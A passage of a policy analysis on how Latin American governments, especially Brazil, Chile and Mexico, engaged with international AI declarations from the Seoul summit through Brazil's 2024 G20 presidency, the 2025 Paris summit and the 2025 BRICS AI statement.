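Brazil's absence from the list is unexplained, so it does not show that Brazil objected to thresholds or to the passages on loss of control. Brazil did not endorse the more detailed Seoul wording, but its endorsement of the Bletchley text still stands.

### What Chile and Mexico said, and what became of the thresholds

Neither Chile nor Mexico is known to have commented publicly on the statement. A comment may well exist in a ministry's archive or on social media, but without it we can't tell which paragraphs mattered to them.

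Two weeks before the summit, Chile's science minister, Etcheverry, presented an AI policy with 177 actions. The government was to complete 100 of them during Boric's term, with 14 ministries monitoring progress, according to Marca Chile. In July she said that Chile wanted "to lead from the awareness of the importance of ethics" in how people deploy AI at home and abroad (Marca Chile, *Chile establishes itself as a leader in artificial intelligence in Latin America*, 2024). Chile had also described its diplomacy in terms of ethics before and after Bletchley. It had now endorsed two texts that addressed loss of control, the second in considerable detail, but its minister kept discussing AI in other terms.

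Chile's acceptance of the idea that machines could evade oversight is therefore real but limited. The Seoul wording is harder to overlook than Bletchley's single paragraph, and a government that rejected the idea would have had good reason not to sign. The only evidence that Mexico accepted it is its signature.

The plan for thresholds would have been a better test, because it required the signatories to act. They had about nine months before the Paris summit of February 2025. There is no sign that the 27 governments published joint proposals in that time, or that Chile or Mexico put forward any of their own. Some technical work may have continued privately, for instance among the safety institutes, but Chile and Mexico were not among the ten countries that, with the EU, had agreed in Seoul to build a network for such research.

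The ministers had stated only an "ambition", so nobody broke a promise. Much also depended on France, the next host, whose officials had already told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics in Paris. Chile and Mexico had no control over that agenda, and the lack of proposals is not evidence that either government had changed its position.

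## Brazil's G20 presidency of 2024: AI as a question of inequality

When the Brazilian government hesitated over its invitation to Seoul, it cited a G20 event it was hosting that same week. Brazil chaired the G20 throughout 2024, which gave it control of the agenda, something no Latin American government had at Bletchley or Seoul. It used that control to treat AI mainly as a question of inequality, first at a meeting of digital economy ministers in Maceió in September and then at the leaders' summit in Rio de Janeiro in November. Both meetings produced texts on AI, neither of which contains frontier-safety language.

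### How Brazil used the chair

Argentina, Brazil and Mexico are the three Latin American members of the G20, according to Scoop's *G20 Leaders Reaffirm Commitment To SDGs, Inclusive Growth* (2024). The group has no permanent secretariat. A different member holds the presidency each year, and that country chooses the priorities, hosts the meetings and leads the drafting. Officials negotiate in working groups, most of which report to the sherpas, the leaders' personal representatives. The groups' drafts go to ministers and then to the leaders. The members decide by consensus, so the presidency can't impose an agreement on them.

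The G20 presidency can keep a dispute from blocking everything else. In Maceió, some members wanted to discuss the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, while others thought the G20 was the wrong place to do so. Brazil recorded the disagreement in a separate G20 chair's statement (2024) and referred the subject to the sherpas.

Brazil set three priorities for its year: social inclusion and the fight against hunger, sustainable development and climate, and the reform of global governance institutions. AI was not among them, but Lula added it to his list during the year, according to The Japan Times (2024). Most of the detailed work fell to the digital economy working group. According to G20 Brasil's *Brasil bets on digital inclusion to reduce inequalities* (2024), an article on the presidency's website, the working group had four priorities:

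- universal and meaningful connectivity, meaning internet access that is affordable and good enough to be useful;
- digital government;
- information integrity, which covers disinformation and hate speech online;
- AI for sustainable development, to which the group's own documents add the reduction of inequality.

By March, when it announced a seminar for the following month, the presidency had decided to treat AI as a question of inequality. G20 Brasil's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Social Equity and Sustainable Development* (2024) described the problem as the uneven global distribution of AI infrastructure and resources, both "tangible and intangible". At the seminar, held in Brasília on 17 April, participants looked for solutions that governments, companies and civil society could adopt, according to G20 Brasil's *Discussion at the G20 centered on the inequality in Artificial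 Intelligence infrastructure* (2024). Brazil started from who had the means to build and use AI, whereas the British hosts of the Bletchley summit had started from what the most capable models might do, and the final texts reflected this difference.

### The Maceió declaration

On 13 September 2024, the ministers agreed on the G20's *Maceió Ministerial Declaration on Digital Inclusion for All* (2024). Its seven-paragraph section on AI has "inequality reduction" in the heading.

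The ministers think AI could either reduce inequality or worsen it. They say that safe and trustworthy AI may spur growth and sustainable development, and they want to use it against poverty. But they note "with concern" that AI may widen digital divides "within and between countries". The only other specific risk in the AI section is biased or discriminatory applications. Otherwise, the ministers mention AI's risks only in general terms, promising to mitigate them.

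The fourth annex to the declaration, which Brazil prepared with support from UNESCO, explains how the divide might come about. To benefit from AI, a country needs physical and digital infrastructure, skilled people, research capacity, suitable institutions and data, including data on its own languages and cultures. On this reasoning, countries that already have these will gain most from AI, and those that lack them will fall further behind unless they receive help.

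The ministers therefore call for cooperation on capacity-building, joint research, knowledge sharing and technology transfer. They want developing countries in particular to gain technical expertise and use data and computing power, and they see potential in open-source technologies and open data. But technology transfer is to be "voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms", so no government or company has to share its technology.

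The ministers want AI systems to draw on representative data that reflects different languages, cultures, racial groups and regions, because they see a danger of discriminatory results. This request applies more to developers than to governments, and the ministers do not say who should check whether developers comply.

The AI section has nothing on jobs, pay or labour rights, and the annex covers work only through education and training. This gap is surprising in a text about inequality, though labour ministers had their own meetings under the Brazilian presidency and may have seemed the right people to deal with these issues.

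The declaration's firmest wording on AI is in the section on information integrity, where the ministers say that AI used to personalise, moderate or generate content should be "ethical, transparent, auditable and accountable", with human oversight. G20 Brasil (2024) reported that this was the first G20 ministerial declaration to address disinformation. Requiring AI systems to be auditable could in principle serve frontier safety too, but the ministers wanted it to keep online information reliable.

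The presidency also produced three documents on AI: the fourth annex, a toolkit for governments to assess their readiness for AI, and a report on how G20 governments use AI in public services. The ministers "welcome" the annex but only record that Brazil presented the toolkit and introduced the report, which suggests that they were less willing to take responsibility for those two.

According to the annex, most members and invited countries were working on their institutions for AI and on digital skills. Publications and patents varied considerably between countries, and few G20 members had detailed strategies for measuring their total spending on AI research and development. The lack of such strategies weakens Brazil's case, because it is hard to say how large the gap between countries is, or whether it is closing, if even large economies can't report what they spend.

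The annex ends by recommending that governments exchange policies so that their rules on AI work together, invest in infrastructure and education with targeted support for poorer countries, and develop governance frameworks that are "agile" and friendly to innovation. It gives no sums or deadlines and names no body to oversee the work. UNESCO (2024) praised the AI chapter as soon as the ministers had agreed on it, but this praise was hardly independent, because UNESCO had worked on the annex.

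### The leaders' text in Rio

The G20's *Rio de Janeiro Leaders' Declaration* (2024), issued on 18 November, describes inequality within and among countries as "at the root of most global challenges" and says that the leaders placed it at the centre of the year's agenda.

Only three of the declaration's 85 paragraphs, numbers 77 to 79 in the official version, are specifically about AI. *The role of social participation in the inclusion of Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchet, 2024), a commentary on the presidency's website, therefore seems to overstate when it says that the declaration made AI a central issue for sustainable development and human rights.

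In paragraph 77, the leaders list subjects that governments must address to make AI "safe, secure, and trustworthy", including human rights, transparency, regulation, safety, human oversight, bias and privacy. They want rules that support innovation and limit risks. They promise to encourage further discussion of international governance, and they recognise the need to include "the voices of developed and developing countries" and the UN's role "alongside other existing fora". They also call for capacity-building in developing countries because digital divides are growing.

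In paragraph 78, which adds what the Maceió text lacked, the leaders acknowledge that AI can create opportunities for workers but also puts their rights and well-being at risk. They encourage companies to consult workers when introducing digital technologies, and they welcome a decision by the G20's labour ministers to establish guidelines on AI at work. They also agree to promote responsible AI to improve education and health and to empower women. The paragraph's only deadline is 2030, for halving the digital gender gap, which the leaders had already promised the year before.

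In paragraph 79 of the declaration, the G20 leaders look forward to more work under South Africa, which held the next G20 presidency, including a possible task force on AI and innovation. Elsewhere, they commit to using digital technologies to reduce inequalities, warn that AI has affected the speed and reach of disinformation, and call for discussion of AI's effects on copyright holders.

On AI, the Rio leaders mostly asked governments to keep talking and to help developing countries take part. Kirton and Warren (2024), in *The Rio Summit's Solid Decision-Making Performance*, count 174 "politically binding" commitments across the whole declaration, against 242 at the previous summit, and grade the result B−. The count is a poor guide to how much a government has to do. In 2023 the leaders had promised to promote cooperation and further discussion on AI governance, and the G20 Research Group's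 *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2024) rated Brazil fully compliant and Argentina partially compliant. The Rio leaders repeated this promise almost word for word, and a government can probably do much of what it requires by attending meetings.

### What was new under Brazil

The G20 had already linked AI to inequality in 2019, when it agreed its *AI Principles* under Japan's presidency. The principles were drawn from a recommendation of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies, and the first one includes reducing "economic, social, gender and other inequalities". The ministers also mentioned new digital divides and the need for capacity-building, and they attached recommendations on a fair transition for workers and on cooperation with developing countries. They endorsed these recommendations less strongly, writing that they "support" the principles but only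 "take note" of the recommendations.

The 2019 principles also contain the G20's clearest general rule on safety. AI systems should work properly and should not pose "unreasonable safety risk" in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions. The ministers at Maceió and the leaders at Rio both reaffirmed the principles, so safety remained part of the G20's position under Brazil's presidency. But the rule applies to any AI system, including one in a medical device, and does not single out the most capable models or the most severe harms.

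The closer comparison is with the leaders' declaration that the G20 issued in New Delhi in September 2023, under India's presidency. (India's AI summit of 2026 was a separate meeting in the same city.) Much of Rio's paragraph 77 comes straight from that text, including most of the list of subjects to address. The leaders did make several changes in Rio:

| Subject | New Delhi, 2023 | Rio, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
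| Place in the declaration | Under technology and digital infrastructure | Under the reform of global governance |
| Who should shape AI governance | Not stated | Both developed and developing countries, with a role for the UN |
| Digital divides and capacity-building | Not in the AI paragraph | Both, within and between countries |
| Workers | Not in the AI paragraph | A paragraph of their own |
| Approach to risk | Take risks into account while maximising benefits | Limit risks while benefiting |
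| Severe harm from frontier AI | None | None |

Some of the new wording reflects what all G20 members had recently accepted at the UN, so Brazil should not be credited with all of the changes. The Maceió ministers cite both the General Assembly resolution that the United States drafted in March 2024 and China's resolution of July 2024 on capacity-building. The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", which replaced "responsible" in one sentence, probably comes from the US-drafted resolution.

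AI's new position in the declaration looks more like Brazil's doing. The 2023 declaration put AI under the same heading as digital identity and payment systems. The Rio declaration put it after the UN, the development banks and the World Trade Organization, in the part about institutions in which developing countries want more influence. This position fits the third of Brazil's priorities for the year, and Lula spoke about AI in the summit session on that subject. For Brazil, inequality in AI was partly about computing power and skills, as in Maceió, and partly about who writes the rules.

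### The Brazilian argument

Luciana Santos, Brazil's science minister, said the country needed to become independent in AI to fight regional inequality and "technological asymmetry between countries". By this argument, a country that only imports AI will stay behind the countries that build it. G20 Brasil (2024) featured her remark, in Portuguese, on its front page.

Santos's argument also supports industrial policy in Brazil, whose interests are not identical to those of poorer countries. If Brazil built strong models, it would narrow the gap with the United States and China but might open one with Paraguay or Bolivia. The argument still applies to those countries, but they may need access to other people's systems, or a regional project, rather than independence.

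In his speech to the second session in Rio, which Brazil's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, Lula said that global stability depends on more representative institutions and that a "plurality of voices" has a balancing effect. He added that this was also key to governance that "maximizes the opportunities and mitigates the risks" of AI. That was the speech's only sentence on AI, and he did not say which risks he meant. Most of the speech was about the Security Council, debt, taxes on the very rich and the failures of what he called neoliberal globalisation.

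Lula cared about AI at the G20 because it was a new field in which institutions could come to preserve privileges before developing countries had secured a place. He had told G7 leaders in June that existing institutions already did this. Before the summit in Rio, The Japan Times reported that he wanted to use the meeting to create a governance framework that included the interests of the Global South. The leaders recognised that developing countries should have a voice, but they did not agree on such a framework or create a body in which those countries could be heard.

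Brazil continued to raise the theme after its presidency ended. It issued a BRICS statement on AI governance in July 2025, and at the next G20 summit, in Johannesburg that November, Lula called for countries to have sovereign control over critical minerals and AI, according to Verdélio (2025), in *G20*. An argument about sovereignty is more assertive than one about inequality, because a state can claim sovereignty over its own resources without asking others to share theirs.

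### The São Luís Declaration

People outside government send the G20 recommendations through its official engagement groups. Four of these groups issued a joint statement on AI on 10 September 2024: the C20 for civil society, the L20 for trade unions, the T20 for think tanks and the W20 for women's organisations. T20 Brasil's *São Luís Declaration* (2024) explains that they named the statement after the city in north-eastern Brazil where the working group and a T20 conference on AI had both met in June. Data Privacy Brasil, which helped organise the conference, says the groups joined forces to give their recommendations more weight.

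In the *São Luís Declaration* (2024), the C20, L20, T20 and W20 share the government's concern with inequality but ask for considerably more. They call for "data justice", which they describe as actively avoiding discrimination and acknowledging global imbalances of power. *Transformação Digital Inclusiva* (2024), an article on the T20's work, treats this concept as part of the task force's theoretical basis. The four groups want rules based on rights as well as risk, so that people can contest automated decisions and see assessments of a system's effects on human rights.

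Few of their more demanding requests appear in the official texts:

| Request in the São Luís Declaration | What ministers or leaders agreed |
|---|---|
| An international scientific panel on AI, based in the Global South | No panel. The Maceió ministers look forward to the report of the UN's advisory body |
| Public reporting by developers on the capabilities and limitations of advanced models | General support for transparency |
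| External audits and mandatory disclosure of human rights assessments for high-risk uses | No general duty. In Maceió, auditable AI in online information, and voluntary options such as access for researchers |
| Diverse and representative data | Included in Maceió |
| Computing power, connectivity and skills for developing countries | Support in principle |
| Development aid to help poorer countries take part | No specific aid for AI |
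| Worker participation, collective bargaining and shorter hours without lower pay | In Rio, encouragement for companies to consult workers about technology. Nothing on shorter hours |
| Reform of intellectual property rules that keep AI data secret | Repeated support for respecting intellectual property |

The engagement groups argue that trade secrets held by multinational companies stifle innovation and make AI systems impossible to explain, while the ministers and leaders refer to intellectual property mainly as something to protect. The groups also raise the very precarious work of people who label data for AI companies, a subject that appears in neither official text.

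The São Luís Declaration is unlikely to explain the points on which the texts agree, because the engagement groups launched it on a Tuesday and officials in Maceió had agreed on their AI text by Wednesday night. The groups may have had more influence earlier, since they had been in contact with the working group for months. The Maceió ministers only "take note" of the groups' efforts and do not name the L20, though their list of groups ends with "among others". The leaders were warmer and praised Brazil for integrating the groups better.

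G20 Brasil reports that on 9 September representatives of the B20, the business group, also gave India, Brazil and South Africa recommendations on digital inclusion, common standards for cybersecurity and data protection, and responsible AI. These were easier for governments to accept than the unions' requests because governments already supported most of what the B20 recommended.

The São Luís Declaration comes closer to frontier-safety language than either official text. The groups cite the Bletchley Declaration, which neither official text mentions, among the initiatives they want to build on. They want a panel comparable to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to address "globally significant risks" from AI. They also ask for public reports on advanced models, which would give outsiders some of the information they need to judge how dangerous a model is. In an article republished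 by IEU Monitoring (2024), members of the T20 task force later connected the proposed panel with better global monitoring of AI risks. However, the groups never name catastrophic harm, weapons or loss of control, and they justify the reports on grounds of accountability, fairness and trust.

### Does the focus on inequality leave severe risks out?

In the official texts of Brazil's G20 presidency, neither the ministers nor the leaders mention frontier AI, catastrophic harm, biological or chemical weapons made with AI's help, or systems that evade human control. They do not ask for tests of advanced models or for thresholds. They do make general commitments to safety and to mitigating risks, and the Rio declaration includes "appropriate human oversight" in a long list. A government could accept all of these while thinking only of bias and privacy.

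The G20's economic mandate explains only part of the omission, because the leaders also discuss wars, nuclear weapons and pandemic preparation in the same Rio declaration. Severe AI risk was also a familiar subject. Fifteen of the 19 countries in the G20 had signed the Bletchley Declaration a year earlier, all except Argentina, Mexico, Russia and South Africa, and Mexico had since signed the more detailed statement in Seoul.

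The best defence of Brazil is that the G20 decides by consensus. Russia had endorsed neither summit text and could have blocked any reference to them. But there is no public sign that Brazil or any other member proposed such wording. As president, Brazil bears more responsibility for the gap than the other members, though the text it inherited from India had the same gap.

A critic can reasonably object that Brazil's approach misdiagnoses part of the problem, because sharing the benefits of AI more fairly does not make a model safer if it can help someone make a pathogen. Poor countries might suffer most from such a pathogen because their health systems are weaker. The G20 also includes the United States, China and the United Kingdom, whose governments have jurisdiction over leading AI developers. By leaving the subject out, Brazil's presidency gave up a rare chance to raise it with all three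 in front of the developing countries.

In 2024 the AI summits were already dealing with frontier risk, and nobody was doing much about access to computing power. The G20 could therefore argue that it didn't need to cover both. That argument is weaker for Brazil than for the G20 as a whole, because Brazil is not listed under the Seoul statement either.

Another reply is that exclusion is a safety problem. No Brazilian official seems to have said this directly during the presidency, though Lula came close when he called a plurality of voices key to mitigating AI's risks. The engagement groups made a similar point when they asked for a scientific panel in the Global South, so that its view of global risks would reflect the whole world. At Bletchley, some participants had already counted access to data and computing power among the main enablers of AI safety.

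There are good reasons to take this reply seriously. A government without specialists can't test the AI systems its hospitals and banks import, or quickly recognise when someone is misusing them. Developers who test mostly in English may miss failures in Portuguese, Spanish or Guaraní. Governments are also less likely to enforce rules they had no part in writing, which matters because a dangerous model can spread to any country where people can run it.

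But the reply supports only some kinds of inclusion. Training a regulator to evaluate models would help with safety, and so would a seat on a scientific panel. Wider access to powerful models could make misuse easier, especially with the open-source systems that the Maceió ministers favour, because users can remove the safeguards from a model they run themselves. The ministers and leaders did not discuss that trade-off. In Maceió, the ministers asked for help so that developing countries could take part in the "development, deployment and use" of AI systems, but not for help with testing them.

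## Paris, February 2025: the statement on inclusive and sustainable AI

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, twelve weeks after the G20 leaders met in Rio. Its declaration, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, is much closer to Brazil's G20 texts than to the Bletchley Declaration. At least five Latin American governments signed it (Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay), compared with only two at each of the earlier AI summits.

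### Six priorities and few measures

The statement has six paragraphs, and a footnote limits it to civilian uses of AI. In the third paragraph, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in English with the rest of the text, the signatories affirm six priorities:

1. making AI more accessible, to reduce digital divides;
2. ensuring that AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
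3. helping innovation to thrive while avoiding market concentration;
4. encouraging uses of AI that are good for work, labour markets and sustainable growth;
5. making AI sustainable for people and the planet;
6. reinforcing international cooperation, so that governments coordinate their governance of AI.

The statement then describes three measures. Nine countries had launched a platform for "public interest AI", meaning AI that serves the public rather than a company's customers. The International Energy Agency was to set up an observatory on AI's energy use. The agency's head, Fatih Birol, said it would open on 10 April, according to Climate Action. A network of other observatories would study AI's effects on jobs. Observatories collect information but don't commit anyone to act on it. The statement includes no measure against market concentration, the priority that could have affected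 the leading AI companies most.

Latin American governments would have found much of the rest familiar. The signatories stress the "need and urgency" of narrowing inequalities and helping developing countries build capacity. Like the G20 ministers in Maceió, they favour open AI models, though within each country's rules. They also reaffirm their commitment to start a global dialogue and a scientific panel on AI at the UN, both of which the General Assembly had agreed to five months earlier in the Global Digital Compact.

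The statement barely refers to Latin America. The signatories acknowledge many earlier initiatives, including the African Union's AI strategy, but not Latin America's Santiago Declaration. None of the upcoming meetings they look forward to was in the region.

### The paragraph on safety

The statement's fifth paragraph, three sentences long, is the only one devoted to safety. The signatories say that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to cooperation on AI safety and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They also promise to keep addressing AI's risks to information integrity and working on transparency.

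None of this is frontier-safety language. The signatories praise two meetings about severe risk without repeating which risks those meetings had found severe, and they leave out thresholds of severe risk. They "note" the promises that companies had made in Seoul, using about the weakest verb available. The one risk they name is to information integrity, which had been a priority of Brazil's G20 presidency.

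More happened on safety outside the statement than in it. The first *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio coordinated, had come out about a week earlier, and CSIS describes side events on frontier AI that focused particularly on loss of control. According to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025), the summit's official Trust in AI track covered the safety report, the companies' commitments and the international network of AI safety institutes, which held its second meeting during the summit. A government that wanted to work on frontier risk in Paris could do so, but the statement its leaders signed offered no support for that work beyond praise for the previous hosts.

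### Who signed

The list of signatories changed several times. The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), an English release from the French president's office dated 11 February, lists Estonia twice. It also lists 13 organisations besides the European and African Union commissions, including UNESCO, the AI company Hugging Face and ALAI, a Latin American internet association. The French version of the same date, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025), omits these 13 organisations and the duplicate entry for Estonia, and adds Cambodia. That leaves 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Uruguay are on both lists, while Colombia and Peru are on neither.

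Those lists were not final. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the Élysée thought more countries might sign in the hours after the event. Climate Action counted 61 countries along with the two unions, and a copy of the statement from Iceland's government has the same total. Colombia is on the Icelandic copy, so it probably signed late.

*AI Action Summit*, by the Paraguayan digital rights organisation TEDIC, adds Peru to the five governments above, and then six more that TEDIC believes signed "the following day". TEDIC's director, Maricarmen Sequera, attended the summit.

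| Government | Élysée, 11 February | Icelandic copy | TEDIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Uruguay | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colombia | No | Yes | Yes |
| Peru | No | No | Yes |
| Argentina, Barbados, Guatemala, Haiti, Jamaica, Panama | No | No | Yes |
| Costa Rica, Paraguay | No | No | No |

The six extra names are very likely a misreading. In the statement's first paragraph, the signatories mention the Paris Pact for People and the Planet, a separate 2023 initiative on development and climate finance. Some copies have a footnote listing the Pact's members, which includes all six names as well as the United Kingdom, which did not sign the AI statement. The increase from 58 countries to 61 also allows only three additions, while TEDIC's count would require eight from Latin America and the Caribbean alone.

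The mistake matters most for Argentina, because by signing, Milei's government would have endorsed a text on inclusion and sustainability that the Trump administration had just rejected. There is no good evidence that Argentina signed. There is also no public explanation for its absence from the signatories, so it would be wrong to call this a refusal.

It is less clear whether Peru signed. TEDIC was right about Colombia, which suggests that it had seen a later list than those of 11 February, and Peru could have been on it. But the Icelandic copy does not include Peru. The Peruvian government also missed an obvious chance to announce a signature on 12 February, when its defence minister, Walter Astudillo, standing in for the prime minister, praised the country's presence in Paris as a commitment to AI for sustainable development. *Government reaffirms commitment to using AI for Peru's sustainable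 development* (2025), a report by the state news agency Andina, does not mention the statement. Peru probably had not signed by then, and may not have signed at all.

Chile is the only Latin American government that endorsed a text at all three summits. Brazil signed again in Paris after its absence from the Seoul lists. Uruguay signed in the last weeks of Lacalle Pou's presidency, so its signature is not evidence of the Orsi government's position.

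### Who went and what they said

Brazil sent its foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, who spoke on 10 February in a panel on effective and inclusive governance. According to the foreign ministry's account, reprinted by O Mundo Diplomático, he warned that AI left without controls "in the hands of a few actors" could have serious consequences for democratic systems. He asked for an inclusive international process in which developing countries were adequately represented and institutions such as the UN took part. Good News Agency's *Brazil places AI governance at top of BRICS, G20 negotiations*, which relays the broadcaster TV BRICS, adds that he raised sovereignty.

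This is close to what Lula had said at the G20 in Rio, except that Vieira named a specific risk and called it serious, while Lula had mentioned AI's risks without naming any. But Vieira's concern was with who controls the technology. Someone worried about frontier risk might also want controls on a handful of powerful companies, so the two positions could lead to some of the same rules. Vieira did not draw that connection in the remarks the ministry published.

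Peru's prime minister, Gustavo Adrianzén, spoke at a session that UNESCO organised. He called for rules that promote technology while protecting privacy and freedom of expression, according to Andina's *PM* (2025). He also met officials from the World Bank, the OECD and UNESCO, and discussed UNESCO's assessment of Peru's readiness for AI. Panama's foreign minister, Javier Martínez-Acha, met Adrianzén in Paris to discuss regional and bilateral affairs. TEDIC lists Costa Rica among the countries that attended. So at least one Latin American government, and possibly three, attended without signing, and nothing suggests that any of them objected to the text.

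Chile's science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, took part in a side event on international cooperation for public-interest AI with a European Commission official and the head of Inria, France's national institute for digital research, according to Inria Chile. It is unclear who represented Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay.

### Chile and the public-interest AI platform

Chile is the only Latin American country among the nine founding members of the public-interest AI platform. The others are Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. The statement's signatories expect the platform to support digital public goods, such as shared datasets and open software, and to help countries with computing power, skills, finance and audits of AI systems. This amounts to capacity-building, and the audits could in principle include safety tests.

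The platform launched as an organisation called Current AI, and the French government announced a $400 million endowment for it. The launch release by Current AI (2025) lists the French government, Google, Salesforce and several American foundations among the "core partners", and Chile as a "country partner". Founding membership may therefore have given Chile less say over the platform than the term suggests. It is unclear what Current AI has done since the launch, or whether Chile has put money into it or received any.

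In Paris, Chile also launched a binational AI centre with France, which Inria's Chilean branch runs. The centre's plans for 2025 included research internships, a way to share computing infrastructure and a first Franco-Chilean AI summit in Chile, according to Inria Chile (2025). Inria Chile also describes a further project to collect high-quality data for generative AI in languages that have little of it, to help preserve cultural heritage and improve public services. These plans offered Chile, which wants computing power and models that work in its own languages, something more tangible than anything in the statement.

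The centre also planned a project on evaluating AI. This could mean checking models for dangerous capabilities or measuring their accuracy or bias, so the plan alone is not evidence of work on frontier safety. Before the summit, Etcheverry said the agreement with France strengthened Chile's position in the "responsible and ethical" development of AI in Latin America, according to Mediabanco. She had described Chile's AI diplomacy in much the same words around the Seoul summit. The platform and the centre gave Chile practical reasons to support the French hosts, whatever it thought of their treatment of safety.

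### Why Britain and the United States stayed out

Britain's complaint concerned global governance and national security, but its spokesperson said that the government agreed with much of the declaration and had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. Pineau and colleagues report another explanation, that Britain would only sign initiatives in its national interest, but this is so general that it could justify almost any decision.

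The United States did not immediately explain its position on the statement. It reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. Beyond that, the best evidence of its position is the speech by Vice President JD Vance, who warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off.

No Latin American government is known to have shared the American or British complaints about the statement. The region's signatories accepted the parts that the Americans reportedly disliked, which had been the core of Brazil's G20 agenda, and did not publicly ask for what the British found lacking.

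### The region's civil society

TEDIC found the statement weak, vague and unenforceable, and symbolic rather than practical. It also criticised the hosts for not consulting civil society and academics on the draft. The complaint about vagueness is largely right, because the signatories attached few measures to their priorities. Enforceability is a less useful test because none of the summit declarations is binding.

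Another complaint, from TEDIC, was that Chile, Brazil and Costa Rica had minimal influence on the agenda, while the African Union had a notable presence. TEDIC quotes Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, which called for a common regional agenda and argued that companies and academics dominated the discussions. TEDIC warns that without a clear strategy the region might become a testing ground for AI. It also notes that Paraguay was absent, but does not explain why.

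Brazilian groups set out their priorities for the summit on 29 January 2025, when the free-expression organisation ARTIGO 19 presented eight themes on behalf of several members of the Rights on the Net Coalition, which works on digital rights. ARTIGO 19 held the event with Brazil's foreign ministry and the French embassy. The coalition's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists the themes as the environment, the place of the Global South, the economic power of large technology companies, sovereignty and investment, elections, public institutions, labour, and discrimination.

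The Paris statement touches on many of these subjects, but usually without the substance of the coalition's demands. The coalition wanted rules to limit concentrated ownership, while the statement only mentions avoiding market concentration. The coalition asked for global funds that poorer states could spend as they chose, which goes well beyond the statement's general support for capacity-building. It wanted protection against layoffs for workers, including those in precarious jobs preparing data for AI companies, but the statement offers only observatories. The event was also too late to have much effect on the wording, because EU governments were voting on the text a week later.

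The coalition asks for continuous human oversight of AI in public institutions so that automated systems do not undermine the legitimacy of government. Severe risk from frontier AI is not among its themes. Vieira's warning about AI in the hands of a few actors is close to the coalition's concern with concentration. His ministry had helped to organise the event, though he may well have reached that view independently.

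TEDIC complained that safety "took a backseat" in Paris and that Vance had shown a dangerous disregard for AI's risks. It meant risks to human rights more than loss of control. According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, also considered the statement vague and urged countries not to sign it. The two groups made much the same criticism of the text but would have added different things to it.

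### Does signing show resistance to frontier-safety language?

Signing the Paris statement does not by itself show that a government put access to AI ahead of safety. Eight of the ten founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes signed it: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. These governments were studying the risks of advanced models while endorsing a statement that barely mentioned those risks. Kenya belonged to the network and also helped to found the public-interest platform, so even a developing country with an interest in access could pursue both.

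The Latin American signatories also had little control over the wording by the time they arrived. France and India, as co-chairs, were responsible for the text. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that all EU delegations had approved it by the evening of 6 February. The Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), circulated the next day, contains the text for adoption at the summit, with only a small change to the title. Governments may have been able to suggest changes earlier, since Australia, for example, sat on the steering committee and in the working groups. It is unknown whether Brazil, Chile or Mexico proposed anything, on safety or any other subject.

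France invited far more countries than Britain had, so the number of Latin American signatures would probably have risen even with a text about frontier risk. The increase therefore doesn't show that the region preferred this agenda to the British one, though it may have, and Vieira's speech is consistent with that.

The statement offers slight evidence that Brazil did not strongly object to the Seoul summit's approach. Brazil had not endorsed the ministers' statement at Seoul, but by signing the Paris statement it praised that summit as essential to cooperation on AI safety. A government with strong objections might have hesitated over that sentence, though it was only one sentence in a text that offered Brazil much else.

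At the Seoul summit, Chile and Mexico had planned to help define thresholds of severe AI risk, and they hoped to have proposals by the Paris summit. The Paris statement did not mention this plan, but both countries signed it, apparently without public comment. South Korea, which had hosted the Seoul summit, also signed.

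## The BRICS statement of 2025 and the New Delhi summit of 2026

Five months after the Paris summit, Brazil led the drafting of a BRICS statement on AI governance. BRICS leaders issued it at their meeting in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July 2025, the first of three documents planned for the summit, as Cardoso reported in *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (2025). India took over the BRICS presidency for 2026 and hosted the fourth AI summit, in New Delhi, that February. Ten of the eleven BRICS members endorsed the New Delhi declaration, although it left out most of what they had asked for in Rio.

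Brazil is the only Latin American member of BRICS. In their main declaration from Rio, the BRICS (2025) leaders welcomed Bolivia and Cuba as "partner countries", a looser status. The AI statement is in the name of the member states' leaders, so it isn't evidence of Bolivia's or Cuba's views.

### What the BRICS leaders asked for

The BRICS leaders want the UN at the centre of AI governance. They call for avoiding fragmentation and duplication "at all costs", and warn that the growing number of governance initiatives may worsen existing inequalities between countries. They do not name the AI summits, but the description fits them. This is awkward for India, which belongs to BRICS and hosted the 2026 summit.

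The BRICS leaders' second demand is digital sovereignty, by which they mean every country's right to write its own rules for AI, develop its own technology and protect its data. Brazil's G20 texts of 2024 had concentrated on inequality. The leaders kept that theme and gave sovereignty equal prominence.

The BRICS leaders say all countries, whatever their level of development, have a right to "benefit from, develop, and use AI". They ask for cooperation to remove financial barriers to research and to make AI technology and "critical components", presumably including advanced chips, easier to obtain. They mention a role for development banks but do not say who should pay.

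The leaders also want fair competition, with market rules that prevent distortions and technical standards that do not keep smaller companies and developing economies out of the market. They want copyright holders to be protected against unauthorised use of their work by AI and paid fairly, but they want this balanced with transparency and the international transfer of technology.

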